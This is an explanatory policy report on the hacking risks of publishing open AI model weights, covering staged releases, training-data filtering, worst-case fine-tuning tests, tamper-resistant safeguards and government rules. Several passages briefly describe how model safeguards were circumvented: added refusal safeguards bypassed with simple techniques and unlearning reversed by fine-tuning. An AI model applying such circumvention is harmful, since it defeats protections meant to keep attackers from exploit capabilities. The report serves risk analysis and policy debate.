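A precautionary approach puts the burden of proof on the developer. Özcan and colleagues take this approach, arguing that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively. The approach is most persuasive when the worst outcome is irreversible and the probabilities are little more than guesses. But withholding the model could also lead to a disaster if defenders needed it to find a flaw before attackers did. A rule against any action with even a small chance of catastrophe could therefore forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

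Nuclear and aviation regulators often set numerical limits on risk instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Rules for certifying airliners require any failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. A regulator who applied the nuclear benchmark to the $1 trillion attack would block the hypothetical release, because the added risk is ten times the limit.

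Whether a release is judged acceptable can depend on the limit chosen for expected harm. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, some AI companies treat $100 billion in damage as a level that calls for extra protection, and the expected damage from the hypothetical release is far below that. Many releases could each stay under a limit while their risks added up, so a regulator would need a limit on the combined risk. Harm from hackers is also harder to estimate than the failure rate of a valve, which engineers can work out from experience and testing, because hackers change their methods when defences improve. Murray and colleagues note that the nuclear and aviation industries took decades to develop their methods for assessing risk.

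Expected value subtracts the $0.25 billion that defenders save from the harm, but the compensation rule doesn't, because a hospital that loses its records is no better off when the same model protects a bank. The victims are therefore owed the full $1.5 billion. The people who gain could afford this and still be better off, but with an open model nobody collects the money. A fund of $1.5 billion also couldn't pay for a $1 trillion attack, so a government would have to cover most of the cost. Greenblatt's case is harder still, because nobody can compensate the dead.

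### Who bears the losses

A total in dollars doesn't show who bears the losses. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that individuals lose about $200 billion a year directly, as much as businesses lose to cybercrime and its aftermath. A $10,000 loss would barely affect a large bank but could ruin a family or close a small shop.

In *Who Pays?*, Surnow expects the heaviest losses from AI-assisted attacks to fall on small companies and on those outside the United States. Criminals prefer rich targets, but rich targets can also afford the best security and are more likely to get access to the strongest closed models. When large companies are hit, they may pass on part of the cost through higher prices and layoffs.

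Insurance spreads some of these losses. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, insured losses from cyberattacks rose from $500 million in 2019 to at least $4 billion a year in the early 2020s, which led to a sharp correction in insurance prices. Insured losses are still a small fraction of the estimated $200 billion that businesses lose each year. If open models made attacks more common, premiums would probably rise, and companies that had not been attacked would bear part of the cost.

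### Who could be held liable

American lawsuits usually target the company that was hacked. Surnow notes that several government bodies sued Change Healthcare for failing to protect people's data, and that the credit company Equifax settled a similar case in 2019. Such lawsuits give companies a reason to improve their security. They seem unfair when a company took reasonable care and the fault was in software it had bought, but the law on software makers' liability is unclear. SolarWinds, for example, was not held liable after attackers spread malware through its product in 2020.

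It is also unsettled whether AI developers are liable for what criminals do with their models. Surnow compares developers to gun makers, who are generally immune from such liability in the United States but can lose that protection if they knowingly break the rules on selling guns. She thinks liability is harder to justify where no rules govern distribution. If she is right, the victim of a hack that used an open model would have a weak case against the model's developer unless a law had restricted the release.

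The victim would also have to show which model the hacker used, and persuade a court that the developer shared responsibility for a stranger's crime and that the hacker couldn't have done the same damage with another model. If the developer was Z.ai or Moonshot, the victim might have to collect any compensation in China.

Making developers pay for all the harm could stop releases that do more good than harm. A company that publishes weights receives only a small part of the benefits, because anyone can use or host the model without paying it. In the example, the company might earn $100 million from a release that brings other people $2 billion in benefits, but face $1.5 billion in expected claims. It would keep the model closed even though the total benefits exceeded the harm. Making developers liable only for careless releases, such as releasing a model without testing it, would reduce this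 problem but leave many victims uncompensated.

One possible compromise is a compensation fund like the one for nuclear accidents. The Price-Anderson Act requires American reactor operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and it caps their liability. A fund for open models could collect money from companies that host them, since those companies have paying customers. Victims could be paid without proving which model the hacker used, but people who ran a model on their own computers would contribute nothing.

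## What developers can do before releasing weights

If courts held developers liable only for careless releases, the courts would need some idea of what a careful release involves. A developer can delay releasing the weights, exclude hacking material from the training data, test what the model could do after an attacker modified it, or keep the most dangerous models closed.

### Delaying the weights

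Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not put its weights on Hugging Face until 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the German site KIberblick. eWeek reports that vetted partners tested the model and that Z.ai added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests but allow defensive testing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

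A delay can give the developer time to test the model and defenders time to fix software, but two weeks is short for either. The added safeguards were weak, since Anthropic later got past them most of the time with simple techniques. Z.ai had also announced the two-week schedule in advance, so it is unclear what test result would have led it to keep the weights closed.

Defenders needed the time more, because maintainers were still working on most of the flaws in Z.ai's ledger. The flaws had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average, and the oldest dated from 1981, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Users had been fairly safe only because nobody could find the flaws.

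In the earlier invented example, a release adds $1 billion of harm over the half-year before a rival publishes an equal model. If the harm comes at a steady rate and the rival doesn't change its plans, a two-week delay prevents roughly $77 million of it, and a 90-day delay prevents nearly half. The real difference between the two delays is probably larger, because the longer one also gives people more time to install patches before the release.

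Delaying the release of weights is a modest inconvenience to users if they can use the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and paid access through Z.ai's own servers, so the delay mainly affected people who needed a private copy. Hosting the model first also lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. But an attacker who knows the weights will arrive in two weeks can wait for them.

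The earlier proposal to give defenders access first would make such a delay compulsory if open models catch up with closed ones. The delay is called a "responsible disclosure" period, after the convention for reporting software flaws. Fixing its length in advance would stop special interests from dragging the process out.

The 90 days usually allowed for fixing a software flaw before it is disclosed would be a natural starting point for a delay before release, though NotPetya showed that many owners take longer than that to install a patch. The delay would help only defenders who could use the model during that time. One sensible way to include volunteers is Z.ai's programme, which according to Axios lets open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. A delay by one company achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, which is the main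 reason to make delays compulsory.

GLM-5.3's licence requires a safety review only from companies that have yearly revenue above $10 billion and offer the model as a service, according to *GLM-5.3*, a report on the Chinese site ifeng. This requirement might affect a large cloud company, but criminal gangs won't seek a review before using the model.

### Removing hacking material from training

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, less useful to attackers. During training, it noticed that the model's hacking ability was rising steadily. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

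Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as Node.js and the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to build an exploit that could run any command. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's results.

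| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. An attacker who tried 20 such flaws would get working exploits for about 16 instead of 18.

Moonshot does not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking. It defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro is also behind DeepSeek's open model, so it may help attackers less than a score of 81% suggests.

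This is a reasonable way to apply marginal risk to a single release, but it only weakly limits open models as a group. If every developer stays three months behind the best closed model, open models will become more dangerous at the same rate as closed ones. The comparison also leaves out the monitoring on closed models.

The cuts seem to have made the model only slightly less useful. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, almost as high as Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. An exact measurement would require giving the same test to the version trained without the cuts. The cuts also affect defenders, because security teams build exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious. Outsiders can test only the released model, so they have to rely on Moonshot for the size of the reduction.

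### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

Removing dangerous material has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. Their models knew much less about the subject and resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey that O'Brien co-wrote. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

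An excellent programming model needs most of the knowledge that goes into an exploit, such as how a program stores data in memory and what happens when an input is longer than the program expects, though it can know almost nothing about dangerous biological viruses. Fixing a crash and exploiting it begin with the same work. A developer can remove from the training data examples of the final steps, in which a hacker turns the crash into control of the computer, but a strong programming model may work those steps out.

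Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws, but the model became better at exploiting them than the company had intended. Developers also have a commercial reason to leave such skills in, because strong coding ability is very valuable to honest customers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, November 2025 update). According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, it is still an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

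Timing may also explain part of the difference between the two results. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and removed material only from later stages of training, so the model retained whatever the base had learned about hacking. A model trained from the start on filtered data might have lost more than 9.5 points, but it might also have become worse at programming.

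Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that users supply. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. This matters more in hacking, where attackers can often give a model the program's source code, the patch and a published description of the flaw. Expertise may still help a model find and use such material, as it does for people, but according to the survey, there was no known direct test of this in large models.

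How a developer filters matters as well. OpenAI found that its filtering had not been effective for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of 2025.

### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Since OpenAI could not rely on filtering, it tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become if an attacker modified it. Ordinary tests measure only the model as released. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI trained a version for misuse in biology and hacking and compared it with other open and closed models. If even that version added little to what people could already get, releasing the weights would add little risk.

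gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on a biology test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Chinese open models that were already available did about as well. The version trained for misuse fell short of o3 in hacking too. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some biological capability but would not greatly extend what was available, and it published the weights.

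The test was the right one to run, but its result was reassuring mainly because comparable models were already public. It is also weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are far better at hacking. As of March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* had found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for misuse before release. Expense doesn't fully explain this, because the survey estimates that some such attacks take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

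A test can find only what the testers manage to get out of the model, and GLM-5.3 shows how much they could miss. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and more than doubled the older model's ExploitBench score. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so in principle anyone with Z.ai's skill and computing power could have made a similar improvement. Testers running a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have missed this if they had assumed the attacker was a small criminal gang, but might have caught it if they had assumed a wealthy government.

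Zhang therefore wants developers to describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before they begin testing. A developer that committed to such a description could not later dismiss a worrying result by saying that real attackers would have less money. Medical researchers publish their plans before a trial for a similar reason, to stop themselves from changing the question after seeing the results.

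Developers would also have to repeat the test whenever they changed a model's training or tools, as Tse and colleagues recommend. Judging GLM-5.3 by GLM-5.2's results would have been a serious mistake, even though the two models have the same architecture.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canadian parliamentarians that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised that withholding the weights is one of the strongest safeguards. But Zhang finds no clear procedure for deciding when a worrying test result should lead a developer to withhold them.

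### Experimental safeguards

Deciding whether to release weights would be easier for developers if the weights stayed safe after someone altered them. Bengio and colleagues judged in November 2025 that technical safeguards for open-weight models were immature. A year later, Tse and colleagues still listed building and testing durable safeguards among the unsolved problems. The main approaches all have serious limitations.

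| Method | How it would work | Main problem so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Extra training suppresses dangerous knowledge | Outside testers reverse it with fine-tuning |
| Separable parts | The developer leaves the dangerous part out of the release | Researchers have shown it only at small scale |
| Split model | Some layers stay on the developer's server | It is slow, and attackers may reconstruct the missing layers |
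| Hardware locking | The model runs only on approved, secure chips | Users need specialised hardware |
| Encrypted model | Only the developer can prepare inputs for it | It is practical only for very small models |
| Fingerprints | Hidden marks identify copies of the model | Attackers can remove them, and they don't prevent an attack |

Unlearning methods show why outside testing matters. Their developers often report that a model resists fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. When other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguard, even the best fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues cite a case where ten unrelated examples were enough. The methods that resist fine-tuning for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

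Encrypted models are even further from practical use. Existing systems can handle tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 is thousands of times larger. Split, locked and encrypted models also lack much of what people want from open weights, because users depend on the developer or on approved hardware to run them. These designs might still be useful while the developer decides whether to release the full weights.

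Training a model with separable parts is more promising for developers who want to serve both the public and vetted defenders. Researchers at Anthropic and the software company AE Studio have worked on this approach, in which the developer tries to confine selected abilities to one part of the model during training. The developer can then publish the rest and keep the complete model on its own servers for security teams. Filtering the training data would require two models, because the defenders' version would need to be trained on material withheld from the public version.

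For hacking, however, the developer would still have to decide which programming skills count as dangerous. If the public part kept everything needed to find and understand bugs, attackers might be able to train it in the rest. But programmers would have little reason to use a public part without those skills.

### Matching openness to the danger

Until such methods work on large models, the most dependable choice is to publish weaker models and keep the most dangerous ones closed. Özcan and colleagues proposed a tiered approach like this in 2025. They pointed out that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, so one rule for all of them made little sense. Tiers could leave most open models unrestricted.

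Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and Z.ai, divide models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk after release | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even if people remove the safeguards | Releases the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protections | Restricts access or releases in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release |

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers what an attacker could get out of it, who might use it, where people would run it and how well society could cope with the harm. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Society's ability to cope can improve, so a model might move from the yellow zone to the green zone once people patch the flaws it can find. But the framework relies on an overall judgement of these factors, so two developers could reasonably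 put the same model in different zones.

The yellow zone is the least convincing part of the scheme. The framework presents GLM-5.3's staged release as a practical example of it, but Z.ai helped write the framework, so this is not independent approval. Restricted access reduces risk only while it lasts. If a model is too dangerous to release without restrictions in the first week, it should stay closed until conditions change, such as a fall in the number of unpatched flaws, rather than open automatically after two weeks.

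A model's size is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published while the main model's weights were still due for release, reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. Anthropic later used Flash to build a reliable attack on Chrome for about $20. Developers would have to test the abilities of each model they publish, including the small ones.

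Tiers also do little if companies can choose their own. Özcan and colleagues warned that one company could do hardly any testing and publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Something similar happened in 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview.

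## How governments decide what may be released

Anthropic had no way to stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, but a government can make rules for every developer in its territory. It can also influence who uses a model, who gets the chips to train one and how well companies protect their computers. By early December 2026 the United States, the European Union, China and Britain had each used some of these powers, but none had banned open-weight models as a category.

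### What each measure can reach

The measures differ in whom they bind and what triggers them. Only defensive preparation protects people against an attacker who already has a copy of the weights.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Effect on an attacker who has a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Companies or agencies in one country | The model's origin | None |
| Required testing before release | Developers the government can punish | High ability, or heavy computing in training | None, but it may stop the next release |
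| Export control on weights | Whoever holds the weights | Giving them to a foreigner | None |
| Limits on chips | Chip sellers and data centres | Supplying a restricted customer | None, but it may slow the next model |
| Action on distillation | People who copy a closed model's outputs | Copying on a large scale | None, but it may slow the next model |
| Defensive preparation | Software makers and possible victims | A known flaw, or a legal duty | Makes attacks more likely to fail |

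Export controls are especially poorly suited to open weights. They require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad or give a foreigner access to it, but American rules generally do not cover technology that is already published. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models and excluded published weights from it. A developer could therefore have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

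Extending the controls to open models would require checking who downloads them. An article in Just Security argues that this would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Even the developer of a closed model may be unable to run such checks at short notice. Khawam explains that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. A download site could check nationalities more slowly, but anyone who passed the check could then share the files with people who had not.

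The other way governments can reach people who hold a copy is to regulate the servers they rent. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. A rule like this would make it harder to run a model as large as GLM-5.3 anonymously, but it would not stop criminals who use foreign cloud companies or break into somebody else's account.

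### American policy on open models

The US government first chose to monitor open models rather than restrict them. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, compare it with set thresholds and prepare to act if a model crossed them. A worrying test result could therefore be enough to prompt action, whereas Scott Alexander's plan relies on a disaster to do so.

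The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, put more weight on rivalry with China. It argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It left the decision to release weights "fundamentally up to the developer" and assigned CAISI to test leading American and foreign models for security risks.

CAISI has since done much of the monitoring that the NTIA recommended. But it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, after Z.ai had released the weights, and it has no power to block a release. The government has also not published a level of hacking ability at which it would restrict an open model, so it doesn't have to act if CAISI reports that a model is dangerous.

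In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The administration presented the details to AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills were expected to undergo testing. Submitting models is voluntary, though executives thought refusing would be risky. Hess (2026) adds in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

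The exemption looks backwards from a security point of view, since testing before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. It made more sense in August than it might later, because American open models were then weaker at hacking than GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and testing them would probably have found little that attackers could not already get. Xinhua reports that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. The framework did not cover Chinese models, so it would not have applied to GLM-5.3 even without the exemption for open weights.

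People can oppose a ban on open models and still support other rules for them. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to the largest developers whether or not they release weights. It requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state stop a release.

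### Restrictions on Chinese models

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a debate about banning Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the administration considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of stealing American research through distillation. Lawfare also reports talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The July open letter was a response to this threat of restrictions.

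The US government had taken only narrow steps by December. In October it barred federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned the ban as an abuse of national security. In November officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this as a way to discourage such use without a new restriction that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

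The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further on 20 November and compared open-weight models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees fear that models will be harder to remove, since people can rename them and build them into other products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want companies to list the AI models inside their products.

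Most of this concerns dependence on China and hidden behaviour in the models, which are real worries but different from the danger of hackers using the weights. The committees also mention that danger, citing public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. American rules on which models Airbnb or a federal contractor may run would not have protected those institutions.

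A ban on use could still affect attackers indirectly by leaving Chinese developers less money for their next model. The effect would be small where American companies run free copies through American hosts, as Airbnb says it does. The effect might grow because, according to the committees, new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Industry continued to resist in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among their benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

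### Chips and distillation

Limits on chips affect future models. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese developers had been using overseas data centres to run American chips they could not import. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

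The rule could considerably lengthen the capability lag. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a similar threat to the whole industry. If closed models kept improving at the same speed, defenders would get a longer head start.

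But chip shortages may also encourage open release. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that Chinese companies struggle to serve their users and train new models with the chips they have. Publishing the weights lets other people supply the computing power. Tighter chip controls could therefore weaken Chinese models while giving their developers another reason to publish them.

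Putting a developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List does not prevent it from publishing its models. American companies need a licence to export controlled technology to organisations on the list. Z.ai, which the House committees call by its older name, Zhipu, was already listed when it released GLM-5.3. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the government had added no Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation.

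Distillation helps a developer improve its model without discovering everything for itself, so stopping it would also slow followers down, though how much is disputed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), one American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

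It is also hard to pursue in court. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), thinks breach of contract is the strongest legal argument in most cases, but terms of service don't bind people who never agreed to them. The firm finds the complaint awkward coming from an industry that has faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books. It thinks only chips can realistically be controlled, because they are scarce and physically traceable, while anyone can copy software at almost no cost.

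### Amodei's position in July

In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei combined several of these measures and rejected a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

He worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, could build stronger AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Open weights have little to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the army.

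He also worries, though less, about criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and about models that don't reliably behave as their developers intend. He thinks open weights may increase these dangers because they are hard to control. But stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. Such a ban would mainly protect firms such as Anthropic from competition, which he says has never been his aim.

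Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other ways around the controls.
- Governments should deter distillation on an industrial scale. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

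The tests matter most for severe cyber incidents, but their effect depends on what happens to a model that fails, which the July statement doesn't specify. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had written in June that governments should block or reverse releases that fall short of high safety standards. Nobody can reverse the release of weights, so governments have to decide before release whether to block an open model.

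Such a test might be almost impossible for a strong open model to pass. The developer of a closed model can point to its filters, monitoring and account bans, but testers would have to assume that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards. So although Amodei is right that he has not proposed banning open models as a category, their supporters are right to suspect that his tests could keep the strongest ones closed.

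### The November proposals and regulatory capture

Amodei published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November. He outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

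Under a proposed speed limit, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) explains that a government agency could also block a training run, even if the company never intended to release the model. To control the pace of frontier development, Amodei prefers limits that apply when a model reaches a certain ability without matching safeguards. He had earlier considered a cap on computing power, but the newer approach rewards companies for making models safer.

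VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's proposal would raise the limits on AI's abilities as companies proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that the proposal included no role for government and no means of enforcement.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's established companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Mandatory tests could favor those companies even if nobody intended it. Mishcon de Reya points out that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei's plan addresses this by exempting less capable models. The firm considers that the right approach but doesn't think AI companies alone should set the threshold.

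The charge is less convincing for the November rules on training, which would fall hardest on frontier companies, including Anthropic, and expose their internal work to outsiders. It is more convincing for rules on release, because they would let a closed company keep selling a model that an open competitor could not publish. An independent agency that set the tests and published its reasons would reduce the risk of capture, but it could not make an open model as controllable as a closed one.

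Slowing the frontier could give cyber defenders less time to prepare before open models catch up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that open models are six months behind and the leading closed companies delay their next advance by three months. If open developers keep moving at their old speed, the lag shrinks to three months and defenders lose half their head start. Open developers would slow down too if they depend on distilling the leaders' models. The risk of a shorter lag is one reason for Amodei to combine his speed limit with controls on chips and distillation.

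Any federal law would have to pass a new Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, but President Trump can still veto their bills. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum standard and let states set stricter rules in most areas.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that covers open-weight models. It exempts developers of genuinely open models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

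The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation for the number of calculations is:

Training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens in the training data

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported using 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, a much smaller model from 2025, so K3 is probably above it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it, which matters for small but capable models such as GLM-5.3 Flash.

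Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists hacking among the risks to assess, and companies that sign it promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

A restrictive licence can also disqualify a model from the exemption. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission wrote that a licence is not open enough if, for example, its restrictions depend on the number of users. The revenue-based condition in GLM-5.3's licence might disqualify that model for a similar reason.

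These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot delete private copies.

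The law covers foreign companies that put models on the EU market, and the Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public download site as doing so. The law therefore probably covers Z.ai and Moonshot. Collecting a fine from a company with few assets in Europe would be difficult, and a developer's risk assessment is unlikely to deter a criminal who downloads the weights.

### China

Xi Jinping, China's leader, told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should encourage "open source and openness". He then asked for "security and controllability", and ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. Because of these later remarks, Webster disagrees with some observers who took the phrase about openness as a decision to keep releasing models whatever the risks. The phrase also dates from a 2017 plan, written before modern language models existed.

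The Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster concludes that officials did not consider the danger of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. China gains users, goodwill and possibly customers for its cloud companies from open release, which also puts pressure on the high prices of American rivals. According to the House committees, China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI system with "international influence".

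Webster thinks the possibility of dissidents using open models is unlikely to change the Communist Party's policy. People in China have to verify their identity to get online and use popular platforms, which makes it hard to organise secretly. The strongest models also need expensive hardware. A dissident with a private copy could write freely but would still struggle to reach many people.

He considers hacking a more plausible reason for Beijing to change course. He wrote this before testers found that GLM-5.3 had closed much of the gap in building exploits. Hackers also target Chinese computers, as the one in Zhuhai who used DeepSeek did.

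The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it limited access to keep an advantage over other countries, it might still let Chinese companies share the weights at home, where hackers could copy them. A rule meant to prevent hacking would have to keep the weights from being published anywhere.

### Britain

Britain has concentrated on measuring the danger and advising potential targets. UK AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months gives defenders a rough deadline but doesn't bind developers. UK AISI's joint test of Kimi K3 with CAISI showed that governments can study a foreign model without the developer's permission once the weights are public.

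Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in May 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. The agency expected AI to shorten that time further and widen the gap between organisations that could keep up and those that could not. Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that November to extend security duties to more suppliers, including companies that manage other organisations' computers.

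This approach works whichever model an attacker uses. Mishcon de Reya compares it to cryptography, where engineers assume an attacker knows how a code works and design it to be secure anyway. The firm thinks keeping weights closed may delay harm without changing the long-term outcome. But defence depends on thousands of separate organisations doing the work, and a hospital that takes four months to install a patch gains little from knowing that it had six months to do so until last spring.

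The four governments weigh access, competition, security and rivalry differently. The table gives a rough judgement based on what they had done by December 2026.

| Government | Access | Competition | Security | Rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High for American models, lower for Chinese ones | High | Rising, but mostly voluntary tests | Very high |
| European Union | High for models below the risk threshold | Medium, with lighter duties for open models | High in law, hard to enforce abroad | Low |
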